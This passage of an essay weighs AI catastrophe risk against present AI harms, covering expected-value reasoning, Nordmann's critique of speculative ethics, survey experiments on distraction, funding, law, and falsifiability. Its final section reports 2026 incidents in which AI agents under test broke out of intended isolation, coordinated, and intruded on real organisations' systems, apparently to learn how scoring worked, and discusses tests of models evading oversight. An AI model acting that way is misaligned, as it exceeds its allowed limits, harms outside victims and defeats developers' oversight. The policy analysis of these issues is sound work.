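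In the worked case, the narrower aim makes only one of the three negative totals positive. A government would hardly value a future in which AI has taken power from its citizens at 0.7. If we lower that value to 0 and leave the rest of the unfavourable version in the first row unchanged, the total rises from −0.0122 to +0.0018. The other two rows remain negative, because a measure that makes rogue AI or a war more likely is bad for living citizens too. In the second row, the value of rogue AI is already 0. In the third, lowering it from 0.1 to 0 still leaves a total of about −0.0001.

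With this reply, officials do not need to know what the distant future is worth, but they still need to know whether a measure works. DiGiovanni would add that the next few decades may be nearly as hard to foresee as the distant future if AI changes the world quickly. Still, officials can gather some of the relevant evidence, such as whether companies that adopt control methods relax their other safeguards, and whether safety tests delay releases or merely help to advertise them. They can also begin with measures that have few ways to go wrong. They can be more confident that incident reporting will not cause a catastrophe than that a halt will not.

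Of the three replies, this one fits best with declining to give precise probabilities. It still needs evidence that a measure is more likely to help than to harm throughout the range of probabilities, but only for effects on people now alive. It is no use to a donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live. A defender who sets aside effects on the distant future when asked how a precaution might backfire also can't cite them to show how much is at stake.

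## Whether the argument favours speculative harms over present ones

A government that counts only people now alive still has to choose which of their problems to work on, and AI already harms some of those people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photo to a picture of a shoplifter. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. Critics who study such harms see spending on a catastrophe that may never happen as neglecting people who need help now.

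### Nordmann on "if and then"

An early version of the objection concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines as though these were about to arrive. Their arguments start with a possible technology ("if") and move to a consequence that demands attention now ("then"), dropping the "if" along the way. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder.

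Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce, so concern for imagined technologies leaves less for real ones. For example, people were discussing mind-reading machines while doctors could already change a patient's mood by stimulating the brain with electrodes. He contrasts this with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

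Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could easily be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that this reverses the burden of proof. He compares it to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution with absolute certainty. The same complaint applies to anyone who moves straight from "nobody can rule out a catastrophe" to "so we should prepare for one".

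The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring. Ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance and would have to give up some of their most important projects. She thinks they should work on whatever matters most, and an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it is bad enough. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a harm merely because it lies in the future. But it replaces Nordmann's rule with a comparison of harms, which requires some idea of how likely each one is and how much the work would help. Someone who declines to give any probabilities can't make that comparison. (Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics.)

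Incredible futures are also harder to identify than Nordmann suggests. He was sceptical about a forecast that brain implants would let paralysed people communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was wrong but not absurd. By 2026, expecting human-level AI around 2050 was an ordinary view among the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. Anyone applying a rule against incredible futures has to judge which futures are credible, and that judgement is itself a forecast.

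Nordmann does think a scenario deserves scrutiny if people are using it to justify research already under way. AI more capable than people meets that test, because companies raise money by promising to build it. He would still ask why anyone should believe the promise, rather than assume it will be kept and plan for the consequences. Several critics of the AI industry ask the same question.

### The critique from AI ethics

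In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the paper's other listed authors objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms from AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

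The four did agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

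Gebru later went further in a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper traces the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies that it connects with eugenics. It argues that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. Even if the history is right, it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since people can worry about a real danger for bad reasons.

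Talk of catastrophe can also help AI companies whether or not the danger is real. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The claim about investment has some support, since Altman credited Yudkowsky's warnings with drawing people into the field. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, adds that people with something to lose often attack the motives of those who warn them, and recommends ignoring such attacks unless they bear on whether the warning is credible.

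The most persuasive version of the critique can grant that catastrophe is possible and that everyone involved is sincere. It holds that present harms are certain and fall mostly on people with little power, while attention, money and legislators' time are limited. Some people who worry about extinction do want it to come first, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes them as addressing a risk that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". On this view, they can always use an argument that needs no forecast to support their claim on those resources, because no evidence can defeat it.

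This combines four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms;
- it takes money from them;
- it leads legislators to write laws for the wrong problem;
- an argument that needs no forecast can never be refuted, so it can support precautions against any harm that someone imagines.

### Attention

The best evidence on attention comes from three online experiments on the public, reported by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants. The first and third used only Americans (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the second used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

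Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three ratings, but the last one did.

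The headlines about existential risk had these effects:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
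| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

People who read about existential risk took it more seriously, and for the most part they didn't take immediate harms less seriously. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

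The drop of 0.42 in the last row is the only result that fits the critics' prediction. It did not reappear in the third experiment, where the reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The equally weighted average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though their title is a little stronger. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it cites the study and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

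One reason for caution is that participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas newspaper editors with limited pages and ministers with limited meetings have to choose between them. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read five headlines, but the critics are worried about years of coverage and about the people who decide on budgets and laws. A change in what ministers discuss could matter a great deal even if public opinion stayed the same.

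Critics and defenders may also mean different things by "distraction", either a fall in the share of attention that present harms get or a fall in the amount. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI a month, 20 of them about present harms, and interest in catastrophe then raises the total to 300, with 40 about present harms. The share falls from 20% to about 13%, but the number of such stories doubles. Someone trying to get a wrongful arrest into the news would probably care more about the number, unless the other 260 stories left readers thinking her case was trivial.

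### Money

On the claim about money, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The sum is large for a small field, whose total budget is hard to establish, but the figure doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so those causes might have received much of the money. Work on present harms from AI lost about $17 million if it would otherwise have received 5% of the money, and $168 million if it would have received half. To choose between these figures, one would need to know how the foundation would have divided its money if it had never worried about AI catastrophe.

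The case for diversion is stronger when one public body has a fixed budget. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. When it renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the critics predicted, since officials who had to choose gave bias a lower priority. But the government stressed national security and crime rather than extinction, and set up a team to study misuse, including the making of child abuse images. Those harms also affect people now, though Gebru and her colleagues would not have replaced bias with them.

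### Law

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about existential risk shift governance towards speculative dangers. They reach this view by comparing three manifestos, one from an institute that fears extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and one from DAIR. Comparing manifestos is a good way to learn what each camp wants, but it can't show what legislators did.

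Oldenburg and Papyshev also mention a large exception, the European Union's AI Act. They write that scholars concerned with present harms informed the act, which concentrates on those harms. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others, such as hiring and policing. It covers catastrophic risk less, mainly through rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The code of practice for those models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

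The timetable is less favourable to people concerned about present harms. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an automated system will therefore wait longer for protection. However, the European Commission proposed the delay mainly because technical standards were late and companies complained of the burden, not because officials were focused on extinction risk. The same amendment also banned AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material.

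Existing law gives little support to the idea that fear of catastrophe has crowded out other rules. A better test would be to look for specific bills on present harms that legislators dropped in favour of work on catastrophic risk. Researchers would also have to check for the opposite effect, where fear of catastrophe leads a legislature to pass a broad AI law it would otherwise have ignored.

Both camps also share opponents. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe how Andreessen dismisses worries about safety and inequality alike in his manifesto. The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected in 2025, would have affected rules about biased software as well as dangerous models.

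### Whether anything could refute the argument

Events could disprove a prediction of catastrophe by 2040, but not the claim that nobody can rule one out. If nothing happens for fifty years, the precautions may have worked, or the catastrophe may be still to come.

Price thinks the unequal burden of proof is correct. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. Criminal courts err toward acquittal, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. For AI that could threaten humanity, he uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

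This is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it provides no point at which to stop. A critic who must show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million can't do so with the evidence available. Price answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by relying on experts, whose probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but the argument then depends on the forecasts it was supposed to do without.

A defender can make a better case by saying in advance what evidence would count against the danger. Suppose a government puts the probability of the dangerous future between 0.1% and 20%. It commissions a test in which AI models have an 80% chance of trying to evade oversight if that future is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't.

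- If the models try to evade oversight, the range becomes about 0.3% to 40%.
- If they don't, it becomes about 0.03% to 7%.
- If a second, unrelated test also finds nothing, the top of the range falls to about 2%.

With the payoffs used earlier, modest preparation is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 3.2%. After two clean results, the estimated risk is below that level, so the argument for precaution no longer holds and the government should stop preparing.

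A defender can reasonably say that a clean result means little, because a dangerous model would hide. But it can't mean nothing unless a bad result also means nothing, since if a clean result is equally likely in both futures, so is a bad one. If models would show the behaviour 10% of the time in the dangerous future and 1% of the time in the benign one, a bad result would be alarming, and the government would need 22 unrelated clean results before it could stop. That is demanding, and repeated tests of one model would hardly count as unrelated, but evidence could still settle the matter.

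Empirical evidence sometimes counts against the danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception and five other properties received the same grade. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Two studies of a model's ability to copy itself pointed in opposite directions.

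Two of the six researchers, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and a third is affiliated with it. If anything, this makes their lukewarm verdict more credible. But Uuk and colleagues limit what a negative finding could show. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and they say weak evidence about those systems doesn't limit what later ones might do. They think researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking irresponsible risks. They also think the theoretical arguments for loss of control still hold after their assessment. Each point is reasonable, but if a defender relies on all three, critics can offer very little that could change the conclusion.

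A funder can reduce this problem by attaching conditions to the money. For example, it could promise to cut a programme's funding by half if three successive generations of models show no attempts to evade oversight in tests designed by outsiders, or if the programme's methods fail when other teams try them. Without such a condition, the critics are right that the argument could justify funding the programme forever.

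### Measures that serve both concerns, and where they compete

Some measures against catastrophe would also help people whom AI already harms. These measures overlap with the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. A reporting system can record both a wrongful arrest and an AI agent that leaves its test environment. Independent auditors can check whether software rejects loan applicants unfairly and whether a model's safeguards work. Whistleblower protections help employees who discover either kind of problem. Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting and outside evaluation, and DAIR similarly calls for transparency and accountability.

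But a law can contain all three measures and still do almost nothing for the people Gebru and her colleagues have in mind. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who report dangers. It mainly concerns catastrophic risk, however, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't require a police department to report arresting the wrong man, or a small company to report that its software rejects disabled job applicants.

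The measures also compete for the same budget. Suppose a reporting system for present harms would cost $10 million a year, a separate one for catastrophic risks another $10 million, and a shared one $14 million. Sharing saves $6 million, so both camps should support it. But if the legislature offers only $10 million, someone has to decide which incidents to leave out. Auditing raises the same problem, since a specialist in employment discrimination can't easily test whether a model will deceive its overseers. Price recommends that people who care about short-term and long-term risks work together, which would help prevent duplication, but they would still have to choose which risks to cover.

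Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators with limited resources take loss of control seriously without diverting resources from risks with better evidence. That would protect existing work on present harms, but regulators would still have to decide how to divide new money. Uuk and colleagues also want regulators to demand less evidence for dangers that are inherently hard to study.

Some policies for preventing a future catastrophe conflict directly with efforts to address present harms. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, for example, might make a catastrophe less likely, but it would give more power to the companies that the critics most want to hold accountable.

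### What the incidents of 2026 change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

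Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. (OpenAI's training pauses followed some of these events.)

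These intrusions are present harms with identifiable victims, and objecting to them requires no forecast. They also show that two leading companies failed to keep their agents within the limits the companies had set. OpenAI was also slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This is good evidence of the need for better containment and monitoring, and for a duty to warn victims quickly.

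The incidents partly fill a gap that Uuk and colleagues found in the earlier research, where most of the evidence came from artificial settings. Here the agents affected real systems that nobody had included in the test. But several cases began with companies asking the agents to carry out hacking tasks, so those cases are weaker evidence of what the same models would do in ordinary use. The incidents also don't show that the agents were seeking power. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored.

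A later British test gives some idea of how often a model might do such things. The AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. It attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The newer model's higher rate counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

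All of this still falls far short of evidence of extinction risk. Uuk and colleagues describe three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited damage and is easy to stop, a "bounded" loss does severe damage but people can still stop it, and a "strict" loss is both severe and hard to stop. The incidents of 2026 mostly look like deviations. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to resist determined efforts to shut them down, keep running on computers that people could not reach, and be able to kill everyone or destroy what people need to survive. They would also need goals that led them to do so. An agent that enters another company's network has taken at most an early step, and its success is almost no evidence about the later ones.

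Gebru and her colleagues could reasonably say that the incidents support their view. People at AI companies decided to run these agents, set up the tests badly and exposed outsiders to the consequences. Calling the agents "rogue" might help the companies by shifting the blame to the software. Someone who fears loss of control would describe the events differently, but both sides would want the companies to report such failures, pay for the damage and let outsiders check their precautions.

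AI agents have already acted outside the limits their developers set, so this is no longer an "if" in Nordmann's sense, and a government can pay for containment and incident reporting based on what has happened. It is still as hypothetical as before that such agents could one day overpower humanity. Research aimed only at that danger still needs a separate justification, and it still competes for money with work on harms that don't involve runaway agents, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, which better containment at OpenAI would not have prevented.
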